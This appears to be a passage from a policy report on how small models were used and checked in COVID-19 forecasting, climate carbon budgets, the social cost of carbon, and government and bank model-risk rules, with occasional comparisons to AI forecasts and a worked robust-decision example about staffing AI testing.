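A very small change in one constant can determine which of the two outcomes occurs. Castro and colleagues' median estimates for Spain were β = 0.425, q = 0.062, p = 0.007 and a removal rate of 0.021 per day. With these values, cases double every 1.7 days at first and eventually about once a month. If 0.3 percent of confined people left each day instead of 0.7 percent, the epidemic would slowly die out. The estimates also imply an R₀ of about 20, which is implausible for the virus itself. Castro and colleagues warn that the fitted constants are only "effective" values that depend on what the model leaves out.

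The model closely fitted Spanish cases up to 29 March 2020. It gave a 26 percent chance that the lockdown would bring the epidemic under control and a 74 percent chance that the lockdown would only slow it. Spain closed all non-essential businesses the next day, and cases peaked around 18 April. Because the policy had changed, the peak does not show that the 26 percent estimate was wrong. Even with data from three weeks after the peak, estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 ranged over about three months.

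Castro and colleagues then fitted the model to data it had generated itself, with no noise or gaps. The possible futures still varied widely, but 97 percent of them correctly showed the epidemic out of control, which is a little less discouraging than the abstract suggests. With perfect data, they could tell whether the lockdown was strong enough but couldn't predict how many people would be infected.

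### A bell curve fitted to deaths

The best-known American forecasts did not use infection equations at first. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, released them on 26 March to help hospitals plan. Its modellers assumed that total deaths per person in each state would follow an S-curve:

D(t) = (K/2)[1 + erf(a(t − b))]

K is the final level, b is the day on which deaths peak, a sets the steepness, and erf is the error function, the accumulated area under a bell curve, so daily deaths rise and fall symmetrically. Most states were far from their peak, so their own data could not determine K, just as early data cannot determine the ceiling of a logistic curve. The modellers relied heavily on Wuhan because it was the only place in their data where the curve had levelled off. They used it to estimate how a delay in social distancing changes the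 final toll or the date of the peak.

Some modelers fitted curves to deaths because limited testing made case counts unreliable and deaths were easier to count. They also had reason to avoid SIR models, many of which assumed that people would go on mixing as before, even though Wuhan had stopped its outbreak with less than half a percent of its people confirmed as infected.

Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, objected that the model had "no epidemiologic basis". It assumed that distancing would work equally well everywhere, although China had imposed tighter restrictions than other countries and had done so after only 17 deaths. They compared it to Farr's law, an old rule that epidemics rise and fall along a normal curve, which cannot produce a second wave. Castro and colleagues also point out that logistic and similar curves cannot produce the months-long plateaus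 that Spain and Italy went through.

### From the time course to the death toll

Officials used several models, according to the transcript of the 31 March briefing (White House, 2020). Deborah Birx, who coordinated the federal response, took her range of 100,000 to 200,000 deaths from groups at Harvard, Columbia, Northeastern and Imperial College London. She used the University of Washington model for the likely time course and told reporters that it "assumes full mitigation".

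That condition soon dropped out of the public argument. On 10 April President Trump mentioned 60,000 deaths and said "we're headed to a number substantially below the 100,000", according to the White House transcript. Good Morning America (2020) traced the 60,000 to "one key model", almost certainly IHME's. Quartz reported that the administration appeared to use the model as a main source for deciding when to lift distancing and send emergency equipment.

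On 17 April, IHME (2020) itself published dates for easing. Vermont, West Virginia, Montana and Hawaii might relax some measures from 4 May, while several other states might have to wait until late June or early July. The dates were when estimated infections would fall below one per million people, and IHME made them conditional on testing, contact tracing and limits on large gatherings. IHME had built the curve for hospital planning and was now using it as what, in the terms used for AI models, is a trigger for action.

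Those dates depended on how fast the epidemic would fade, which the bell shape largely determined in advance. The same release projected a peak of 2,481 deaths on 15 April and a total of 60,308. A single bell curve with that peak and total falls below ten deaths a day about a month after the peak. The national forecast added up many state curves, so its decline would have been more gradual, but each state's curve was also symmetric.

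By the evening of 4 August, Johns Hopkins University had counted 156,668 American deaths from COVID-19 (Medical Xpress, *US adds 1,300 virus deaths in 24 hours*, 2020).

| IHME forecast | Projected deaths | 95 percent range | Actual toll inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March (next four months) | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 | Yes, near the top |
| 17 April (to 4 August) | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 | No |
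| 4 May (to 4 August) | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 | Yes |

The April forecast had three more weeks of data than the first one but was less accurate, predicting well under half the actual toll. New York's forecasts were just as unstable. According to Jewell and colleagues, the state's projected deaths rose from 10,243 to 15,546 between 27 and 30 March. By 4 May the projection was 32,132, and the bottom of its range was above the top of both March ranges. Some of that increase may have come from New York City's decision in April to report presumptive deaths as well as confirmed ones.

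### Checking the intervals

Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, compared IHME's next-day forecasts of deaths with the deaths each state reported. About 5 percent of states should fall outside a 95 percent interval, but 73, 67, 76 and 51 percent did on the four days from 30 March to 2 April.

This test was somewhat harsh because IHME's intervals covered uncertainty about the curve, whereas daily counts also vary with uneven reporting. On 30 March, 47 percent of states reported deaths below their interval and 26 percent above it. A day later, 16 percent were below and 51 percent above, which looks more like irregular reporting than a steady bias. But a hospital using the interval to decide how many beds or staff to prepare needed a range for actual deaths.

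The April versions did much better, with 74 to 100 percent of states inside the next-day interval. Marchant and colleagues found that the improvement probably came from much wider intervals, since the central forecasts had not improved. When IHME revised the model in early May, the intervals narrowed and coverage fell to 45 percent, mostly because the forecasts were now too high.

Other models besides IHME's also forecast poorly. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) tested four models of daily deaths in New York State from 25 March to 5 June. Only 10.2 percent of their predictions were within 10 percent of the actual figure, and no model was clearly better than the others.

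### Was it a forecast?

The main defence of IHME is that critics misread its model. *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021) argues that the model made a conditional projection. The first version assumed that every state would adopt strict distancing within a week and keep it up throughout the epidemic. On that reading, 81,114 deaths was the outcome if nearly everything went right, so the projection was much grimmer than the public realised.

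This explains part of the gap in the August total, because many states had begun to reopen by May. It does not explain the next-day misses, because people usually die weeks after infection, so a change of policy cannot affect the next day's deaths. IHME also called its numbers forecasts. In April its director, Christopher Murray, answered critics by comparing them with economic and weather forecasts, which modellers revise as new data arrive.

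On 4 May IHME joined its death curve to a model of disease transmission, which let it represent changes in mobility, testing and distancing rules, and therefore a resurgence (IHME, 2020). The projected US toll was more than double the projection from 17 days earlier. IHME attributed the increase to rising mobility and to the 31 states that it expected to ease distancing by 11 May. Its forecasts for Britain, Italy, France, Spain and Germany also rose, although it had not yet applied the new method to Europe. This suggests that the old curve had been too optimistic even without American reopening.

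The new projection was still 14 percent below the eventual toll, but the toll fell within its range. The change also let officials estimate what would happen if a state lifted its rules, which they could not do with the bell curve.

### What the growth rate alone could support

None of these failures made it wrong to act early. If infections grow at 0.2 a day, waiting a week multiplies them by about four, whichever pair of rates in the first table is correct. The death toll could also be roughly estimated. If 0.5 to 1 percent of infected people die, the two epidemics in that table would kill between 1.1 million and 3.1 million people in a country of 330 million that did nothing. The models Birx cited gave 1.5 million to 2.2 million deaths. A government could see that doing nothing would be disastrous without knowing which estimate was right.

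Critics of the forecasts also supported urgent action. Jewell and colleagues backed shelter-in-place orders and preparations for a surge in hospital patients. Castro and colleagues advised the strongest possible measures as early as possible, because nobody could tell from the early curve whether weaker ones would be enough.

We cannot use the same reasoning to work out exactly how many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* concludes from modelling that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson replied that the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

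They are right that the figure is a model's output, since nobody observed an earlier lockdown. It comes from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College and amounts to a 48 percent reduction in first-wave deaths. If the whole wave shrinks in proportion to infections at the start of lockdown, this implies that infections were doubling about once a week, far slower than in the first table. We can therefore be much more confident that an earlier lockdown would have saved many lives than in the number itself.

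Early growth also can't show when to end a lockdown or whether it does more good than harm. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of the UK's four governments had a strategy for leaving the first lockdown. Officials who needed an exit date had to use models that forecast the whole curve, and early data determined the later part of the curve least.

### What pooling did

Jewell and colleagues advised policymakers to compare several models. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had just begun to organise such comparisons through the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, launched in early April 2020. The hub collected forecasts from over 90 teams, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week it combined the latest forecasts into a single *ensemble* forecast, which the CDC published.

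In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models, including the ensemble, on forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. Many of the researchers had built models that were being scored, but the Hub had stored every forecast before the outcome was known, so the test was out-of-sample. The score penalised wide intervals and outcomes that fell outside them. The baseline predicted that next week's deaths would equal last week's, with a range based on past changes.

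| Model | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model (UMass-MechBayes) | 0.63 | 93% |
| IHME's later transmission model | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| Worst single model | 3.17 | 87% |

Nine of the 26 submitted models did no better than the baseline. IHME's later model had 21 percent less error than the baseline, but its intervals were still much too narrow.

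The ensemble barely beat the best single model, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which model that would be. The ensemble was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location. It ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, although it produced the best forecast less often than any other model. An official who has to choose a source in advance should value that consistency.

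Averaging helps when models err in different directions. If the truth is 100 and two models predict 80 and 130, their average misses by only 5. If they predict 80 and 90, the average misses by 15, more than the better model does. Errors in the same direction were common when the epidemic changed course. Cramer and colleagues found that models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and the ensemble shared this bias. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95 percent intervals contained less than 80 percent of outcomes. An average of AI timeline models that share their main equations would have the same weakness.

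Pooling also did not make distant forecasts reliable. Across all teams, errors were about 76 percent larger at four weeks than at one week. Only two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all fifty states, and their errors at 20 weeks were roughly three to four times as large as at one week. IHME's first forecast of the national death toll extended about 17 weeks ahead.

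## Climate policy: a small model that held and a small model that did not settle the question

The errors in the COVID-19 forecasts grew within weeks. Several climate projections from the 1970s, also made with small models, covered decades, and most were roughly right. Climate policy uses two kinds of small model. One estimates how much warming carbon dioxide emissions cause, and the other puts a monetary value on the effects of that warming. Governments have used both to decide how far to cut emissions, but the evidence for one is very different from the evidence for the other.

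### One number for warming per tonne

The first model is a straight line:

ΔT = κE

E is all the carbon dioxide (CO2) people have emitted since the industrial revolution, minus any they have removed. ΔT is the warming it causes, and κ is the only parameter. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the United Nations. Its 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* put κ at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63, and described the relation between E and ΔT as near-linear.

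As a rough check, people emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2019, and multiplying that by κ gives 1.08°C of warming. Human activity had warmed the planet by about 1.07°C by the 2010s. The match is partly luck, because the observed figure also includes warming from other greenhouse gases and cooling from airborne particles.

The equation contains no dates, so a tonne emitted in 1950 counts about as much as a tonne emitted today. It also implies that, for any positive κ, warming from CO2 stops only when net emissions reach zero. A government can therefore adopt a net-zero goal without knowing κ, but it needs κ to decide how much CO2 the world can emit before then.

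### Working out a carbon budget

That amount is the *carbon budget*. Suppose the limit is 1.5°C. Warming averaged 1.07°C in 2010–2019, which leaves 0.43°C. If other gases and particles add another 0.11°C, CO2 can add 0.32°C. Dividing that by κ gives about 710 billion tonnes from the middle of that decade. People emitted roughly 210 billion tonnes from 2015 to 2019, so about 500 billion remained at the start of 2020, which is also the IPCC's central estimate.

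With κ at 0.63 the same sum gives about 300 billion tonnes, and with κ at 0.27 about 975 billion. The IPCC's own figures, in billions of tonnes from the start of 2020, depend on how sure a government wants to be of staying below the limit:

| Limit | 17% chance | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 900 | 650 | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 2.0°C | 2,300 | 1,700 | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 |

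Like the financing gap in aid, the budget is a difference between larger numbers, which makes it sensitive to small errors in them. An error of 0.1°C in the estimate of past warming changes the budget by about 220 billion tonnes, and so does a plausible difference in how fast countries cut methane and other gases. Better methods had made the 1.5°C budget 300 to 350 billion tonnes larger than in the IPCC's previous assessment, after allowing for emissions in between. Without those improvements, the estimate of 500 billion tonnes would have been 150 to 200 billion.

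In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) put the remaining 1.5°C budget at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current 43.3 billion a year. The uncertainty about other gases is now larger than the whole budget. The exact figure is therefore close to useless, although the budget is certainly small. The 2°C budget is still large enough that the same errors matter much less.

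### Why one parameter can carry this much

Physicists can measure in a laboratory how strongly CO2 absorbs heat, without using the temperature record. Each doubling of CO2 in the atmosphere traps about 3.7 more watts per square metre. Going from 280 to 420 parts per million adds 2.2 watts, but the next 140 parts add only 1.5. On its own, this would make later tonnes warm the planet less than earlier ones. But the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of CO2 as emissions accumulate, so more of each later tonne stays in the air. The two effects roughly cancel, which is why the line relating warming to total emissions is nearly straight.

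The cancellation is not a law of nature and could fail far outside past experience. The IPCC has high confidence in a constant κ only over a stated range of total emissions. It also sees limited evidence for using the line once people remove more CO2 than they emit.

When the IPCC plots warming against total emissions, the historical record and the results of complex climate models for five very different emission scenarios all fall close to a straight line. The models simulate the atmosphere, the oceans and the carbon cycle in detail and were not built to produce this line. They differ more in the slope, κ, than in the shape of the relationship, and the top of κ's likely range is 2.3 times the bottom. That is a wide range for a parameter with this much influence, but κ combines the effects of clouds, ocean currents and forests, and researchers know the combined effect better than most of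 the individual ones.

The historical record also covers much of the range of emissions relevant to policy. Emitting the whole central budget for 2°C would add 56 percent to cumulative emissions up to 2019. κ also passes Lucas's test, because the atmosphere does not respond to expectations about policy, and a tonne of CO2 traps as much heat under a carbon tax as without one.

### Fifty years of projections

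*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2019) checked earlier models' projections of global temperature. The team searched the literature for projections that also stated future CO2 levels and found 14 in papers published between 1970 and 1993. They added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports, for a total of 17. Several of the oldest projections came from models about as small as the ones in this report. Those climate models took a CO2 forecast and an estimate of how much warming a doubling of CO2 would cause.

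They compared each projection with observed temperatures from its publication to 2017, or to the projection's last year if that came earlier. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95 percent interval for the difference between them included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four predicted too much warming, and three predicted too little.

A climate model can get the physics right and still get the temperature wrong, because nobody can foresee how much coal people will burn. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of *forcing*, the extra heat that gases and particles trap. This corrects for errors in projected methane and industrial gases as well as CO2. On this measure, 14 of the 17 models were consistent with observations.

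The best-known case is the 1988 projection by James Hansen's team at NASA, which Hansen presented to Congress. Its middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54 percent, but it also had forcing growing 27 percent faster than it did, mainly because the team expected more methane and industrial gases. Correcting for this leaves an overestimate of about 21 percent, which is within the uncertainty.

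The net rise from ten to 14 includes one loss, a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell that matched the temperature record but failed the second test because its climate was too sensitive. Several models from the 1970s shared two errors. They ignored the oceans' slow uptake of heat and assumed that the planet warms at once, which made them too warm. They also left out every greenhouse gas except CO2, which made them too cool.

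The test was also fairly lenient, because a noisy record makes it hard for a projection to fail. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average score was 0.69 on both measures, so correcting the forcing allowed more projections to pass but did not raise the average.

Even so, this is a much harder test than any model of AI's impact has faced. In 1970 many scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, and a curve fitted to recent temperatures would not have predicted the warming that followed. However, the evaluation tests only how temperature responds to forcing. It does not test how much of the emitted CO2 stays in the air, and most of the early projections overestimated future CO2 levels.

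The economist William Nordhaus of Yale produced one of the 17 in 1977. It predicted too much warming over time but passed once the forcing was corrected. Nordhaus later built the best known of the models that estimate the economic damage from warming.

### Putting a price on a tonne

The *social cost of carbon* is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of CO2. Economists estimate it with *integrated assessment models*. GATE, Epoch AI's growth model, is modelled on these. The American government used Nordhaus's DICE, PAGE and FUND. An analyst runs the model once, adds a tonne of CO2 and runs it again. The social cost is the difference in income over the following centuries, converted to today's money.

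The step from warming to lost income is the *damage function*. In the 2008 version of DICE it was

L(T) = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

where T is warming and L is the share of output that remains. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, objected that no theory gives this equation its shape and that no data exist from which to estimate π₁ and π₂. According to Pindyck, an economist at MIT, modellers usually choose values that give almost no loss at 1°C, 1 or 2 percent at 2°C, and 2 to 4 percent at 3 or 4°C. Nordhaus had cited an IPCC statement that 4°C could cost 1 to 5 percent of world output, but the IPCC had taken those figures from a survey of integrated assessment models. Pindyck called the functions "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation".

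The consequences show up at high temperatures. With π₁ at zero, one damage function gives a loss of 4 percent of output at 4°C. A second, also with π₁ at zero, adds a term in T⁶ just large enough to raise that loss to 5 percent.

| Warming | Loss, T² only | Loss, with T⁶ term |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4°C | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 5°C | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| 7°C | 11.3% | 30.7% |

Both fit the IPCC's 1 to 5 percent range, and no observation could show which was right. Pindyck thought that the social cost of carbon depends most on the small chance of a catastrophe, and that the models provide no useful information about it.

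He also doubted that warming lowers only the level of output. A study of 136 countries over 50 years had found that higher temperatures also reduce the growth rate of output. A one-off loss of 2 percent stays at 2 percent, but growth that is a tenth of a percentage point lower every year leaves output about 5 percent lower after 50 years and almost 10 percent lower after a century.

"Completely made up" is somewhat too harsh for DICE. Its damage function combines estimates for particular industries and regions, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank also critical of the model. Nobody fitted the function to historical data on temperature and output, but it did draw on studies of real effects. Those studies cover small temperature changes over short periods, which is Pindyck's stronger point.

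### The discount rate

Better data on damage would not settle the number. Most of the harm falls on people not yet born, so the number depends on the *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which the model marks down future losses. At 2 percent, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $138 today. At 3 percent it is worth $52, at 5.5 percent about $5, and at 7 percent about $1.

Nordhaus chose a discount rate of about 5.5 percent to match returns in financial markets, and got a social cost of carbon of around $20 a tonne or less. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government, argued that it is unethical to value people less because they are born later, so he used a much lower rate and got more than $200. Pindyck points out that each would have come close to the other's answer by using the other's assumptions. No experiment could show which rate is right, because the choice is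 partly moral.

The modellers knew about these weaknesses. In *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling*, Nordhaus (2011) listed the discount rate, uncertainty and the social cost of carbon among the field's open questions.

### Why leaving the number out means zero

The main defence of using the number anyway is that leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. When an American agency proposes a rule, it adds up the costs and benefits in dollars, so if it puts no value on the CO2 that the rule prevents, the total is the same as if that CO2 did no damage. Almost no economist defends a value of zero. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in a 2007 decision on fuel-economy standards, holding that the value of cutting emissions was uncertain but certainly not zero. The Congressional Budget Office is in the same position with AI, since a baseline that left out AI would still imply an estimate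 of its effect.

This argument justifies using some positive number, but it doesn't show which one. How much that matters depends on the rule. A rule that cuts emissions at $15 a tonne is worth having whether the social cost of carbon is $21, $33 or $200, so an official needs only a rough estimate. But whether a rule that costs $100 a tonne passes depends on the discount rate used to estimate the social cost.

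An agency could also leave CO2 out of the dollar total, report the tonnes beside it, and let the official who signs the rule weigh them. This avoids false precision, but it works only if somebody does weigh them.

Pindyck also opposed governments treating the damage as zero. He compared cutting emissions to buying insurance against a catastrophe, and had argued elsewhere for starting with a carbon tax at roughly the official value. *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, accepted that his criticisms were important but said that opponents of climate policy had misread them.

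### From $21 to no number

American agencies have used estimates of the social cost of greenhouse gases since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). An interagency working group produced the first government-wide value in 2010. It ran the models DICE, PAGE and FUND with a range of inputs and published a central value and three others, as Metcalf and Stock (2017) describe. The group used a middle discount rate of 3 percent without claiming that it was correct.

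| Date | What changed | Dollars per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | First government-wide estimate | 21 |
| 2013 | New versions of the same three models | 33 |
| 2017–2020 | First Trump administration counts only damage inside the US and adds a 7 percent discount rate | about 1 to 7 |
| 2021 | Biden administration restores the earlier method, adjusted for inflation | 51 |
| 2023 | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses new damage studies and a 2 percent rate | 190 |
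| 2025 | Second Trump administration withdraws the estimate | none |

The largest fall came from two choices, about whose losses to count and how much weight to give them, with no new evidence about the damage. The rise to $190 came partly from better evidence and partly from the lower discount rate. The EPA also published values of $120 at a 2.5 percent discount rate and $340 at 1.5 percent, so lowering the rate by one percentage point nearly tripled the estimate.

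On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump signed an order that disbanded the working group. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies that the government no longer kept a uniform estimate. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) expected that agencies would have to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their cases. He wrote that even agencies required by court rulings to count tonnes of emissions should not convert them to dollars, because the uncertainties "are too great". He listed eight uncertainties, including the discount rate, future economic growth and the link between climate and the economy.

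Much of that list could have come from Pindyck, but Clark reached the opposite conclusion about policy. His list also includes doubt that human emissions are changing the climate at all, though the temperature record and the projections described above leave little room for it. Uncertainty about catastrophe is a reason to expect the true cost to be higher than the models' central values, so it is a poor reason to set it at zero.

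The effect was immediate. In June 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal limits on carbon pollution from power plants. Its analysis put no money value on the climate damage, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. In February 2026 the administration revoked the "endangerment finding", the 2009 ruling that greenhouse gases threaten human health, which had obliged the EPA to regulate them. *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026) expected several legal challenges. As of December 2026, the United States has no official social cost of carbon.

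### Same decisions, different evidence

| | Emissions to warming | Warming to damage |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 | 2 in DICE, plus the discount rate |
| Where the values come from | Physics, complex models and the temperature record | Studies of single industries and regions, and judgement |
| Check against later data | 14 of 17 past projections consistent on forcing | None |
| Spread | 0.27 to 0.63°C per 1,000 billion tonnes | $1 to $190 a tonne in official use |

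The choice between limiting warming to 1.5°C or 2°C is moral and political, but governments make it before they use the line from emissions to warming, and it doesn't affect κ. The social cost of carbon has a moral choice among its inputs, so someone who reads "$190" can't see how much of it comes from evidence about damage and how much from a view about future generations. That moral input is probably why the number changed with each administration, while the estimate of κ changed only with the science.

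By 2017 researchers could compare Nordhaus's 1977 temperature projection with 40 years of measurements, but nobody can yet do the same for a damage function like his. The T² version in the table of losses implies that 1°C of warming costs about a quarter of a percent of output, which is far too little to detect in half a century of economic growth. The two versions won't differ enough to tell apart until the world has warmed by 4 or 5°C.

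## How public bodies limit the weight placed on a model

American regulators once relied heavily on an estimate of the social cost of carbon and then stopped using one, largely because of who held office. Some public bodies have general rules for how thoroughly staff must check a model and how they may use it, and these apply whether or not people like the model's result. Britain revised its rules for government analysts in 2025, and American bank regulators revised theirs in April 2026.

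### The British rules

The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) sets out the British rules for all analysis that supports government decisions. It defines four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst carries it out, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checks were good enough. In a small project one person may hold several roles, but nobody may be both analyst and assurer.

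How much checking a model needs depends on how likely an error is and how much damage it would do. A model needs more checking if a decision depends heavily on it or if its method is new. Most models of AI's impact would need a lot.

Analysts keep logs of their data, decisions and assumptions. Each entry in the assumptions log should describe an assumption, estimate its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. Suppose a ministry wanted to adopt the skill-loss model's rule that people do 20 percent of their tasks without AI. The log would need entries for the model's assumed values, such as the strength of social pressure to use AI. An honest analyst would have to note under reliability that these values did not come from data, and a named official would have to sign off the entries.

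The analyst must also describe the limits on using the results. An analysis can have a "sunset date", after which nobody should use it. That would suit AI forecasts, since ratings of what GPT-4 could do were still used in growth estimates long after better systems had replaced it. Departments should publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year, but they may leave out a model if people might change their behaviour on learning about it, a problem similar to the one Lucas described.

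The weak point is that the analyst "shall" describe a model's limits, while the commissioner only "should" respect them. "Shall" marks a duty, and "should" marks advice that a department can depart from if it explains why.

### The rules for American banks

*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes a small model that banks used before the 2008 financial crisis to price bundles of mortgages. The model needed an estimate of how often two borrowers would default together, and the data came from a short period of rising house prices, when that rarely happened. The estimate failed when prices fell, and banks lost money.

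The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three regulators issued jointly, replaces guidance from 2011. Under the current rules, banks should judge a model's risk by its assumptions, complexity and data, and also by its purpose and how much money depends on it. Even a sound model is risky if a bank misuses it.

The people who challenge a model need enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. For example, titotal's critique of the AI 2027 timeline model was expert and independent, but titotal had no standing to require changes, so the forecasters made corrections only because they chose to.

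Validation involves examining a model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with what happened, and monitoring it in use. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If it urgently needs the model sooner, it should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A model put to a new use should be analyzed again. IHME's death curve, built for hospital planning and then used to suggest reopening dates, would have needed a second review. Banks should also consider the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions. Many AI forecasts similarly share METR's time-horizon curve.

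The guidance is much vaguer on documentation than the British rules. It describes a model inventory as common practice and recommends "adequate" records, without listing what they must contain. It also has little legal force. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, states that banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI.

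It also excludes simple arithmetic of the kind people do in spreadsheets. Acemoglu's productivity estimate is one multiplication, and the financing gap is a multiplication and a subtraction. A bank could argue that neither is a model, although both rest on economic theory and the financing gap helped direct aid for decades.

### Auditing the assumptions

Independent reviewers can follow either set of rules and still check only what the modeller chose to write down. *Sensitivity auditing*, which Saltelli and colleagues proposed, covers more and aims to find the sensitive assumptions before a critic does. Besides running a sensitivity analysis, an auditor asks whether the mathematics serves more to persuade than to explain, what assumptions the modellers have stopped noticing, whether anyone has understated or overstated the uncertainty, whether outsiders can see how the model works, and whether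 the model answers the right question.

The Dutch government asked its public health institute how many children would get leukaemia from overhead power lines if the lines caused the disease. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, out of about 110. A later audit identified 35 assumptions behind the figure, and a workshop that included the institute's own experts ranked them by influence. The most influential tended to have the weakest support. Many of the worst assumptions were built into numbers the institute had borrowed from other fields, where its own checks would not have found them.

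The numerical part of an audit has to vary all the uncertain inputs at once. Many analysts change one at a time and keep the others at their central values, which misses almost every combination. If each input can range from −1 to 1, every point they test lies within 1 of the centre. With two inputs, that region is 79 percent of the space. With eight, as in Kwa's AI timeline model, it is 1.6 percent, and with ten it is 0.25 percent.

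The economist Edward Leamer proposed that a sensitivity analysis shows a conclusion to be sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of answers is narrow enough to be useful. Many models would fail this test, which may be why few modellers try it. *sensobol* (2021), a paper on software for sensitivity analysis, gives the "destructive honesty" of such analyses as one reason people avoid them.

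In June 2020, as governments were relying on epidemic models, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) set out these ideas in a short manifesto, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*. They asked modellers to assess uncertainty, avoid needless complexity, match a model to its purpose, consider what happens when people fixate on a number, and admit ignorance. Their example of needless complexity is a model of the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The model had 286 sub-models, but nobody knew to within a factor of a thousand how fast water would seep down to the waste.

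They also criticised the forecast of 510,000 British COVID-19 deaths if the government did nothing as too precise, because the modellers' own limited analysis gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000. The criticism is fair, but 410,000 deaths would have called for the same urgent action, so the excess precision did no harm to that decision.

*Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) audited the PISA tests, whose scores Park and colleagues used to fit their skill-loss model. The published uncertainty in each country's score is only its standard error. It omits the effect of which pupils took the test, although some countries excluded more than 5 percent of pupils, above the organisers' limit. A model fitted to these scores has the same problem, and its narrow intervals do not reflect it.

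The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2025) advises officials to extend sensitivity analysis to auditing when people disagree about what the problem is, and warns against "quantification at all costs". Auditing can also be abused. Saltelli and colleagues point out that tobacco companies exaggerated uncertainty to resist the evidence on smoking. A list of a model's uncertainties, like Clark's for the social cost of carbon, therefore isn't an audit until somebody shows how much each one affects the decision.

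### Testing policies instead of forecasts

An audit may find that no forecast is good enough to choose a policy. *Robust decision making*, a method from RAND, is meant for such cases. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with planning around a best estimate. The method suits what Lempert calls deep uncertainty, in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how likely different futures are or what their actions would do.

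The analyst begins with candidate policies and works out how to measure success. She then runs each policy through many combinations of parameters and model structures, looks for the conditions in which it fails, and uses those failures to improve it. Finally, she compares the costs of the surviving policies. Lempert (2016) calls a strategy robust if it does well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of uncertainties, even if it is not the best in any single future.

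Here is a small example with made-up figures. A government will need a full team to test AI systems once their time horizon reaches 640 hours, four doublings above today's 40. The team costs £10 million a month, and every month without it after that point does £30 million of harm. The government compares two policies over three years:

- **Fixed date.** The full team starts in month 16, when the central forecast puts the horizon at 640 hours.
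- **Trigger.** A small team starts now and costs £2 million a month. When the measured horizon reaches 160 hours, the government starts hiring, and the full team takes over six months later.

In the steady model, the horizon doubles every four months. In the accelerating model, each doubling takes 25 percent less time than the one before. In the third model, the horizon levels off at 100 hours.

| Model | Reaches 160 hours | Reaches 640 hours | Cost of fixed date | Cost of trigger |
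|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | month 8 | month 16 | £200m | £248m |
| Accelerating | month 7 | month 11 | £352m | £318m |
| Levelling off | never | never | £200m | £72m |

The fixed date costs £48 million less than the trigger if the central forecast is right, but £34 million and £128 million more under the other two models. If the government accepts any policy that costs at most £60 million more than the alternative, the trigger is acceptable under all three models and the fixed date under two.

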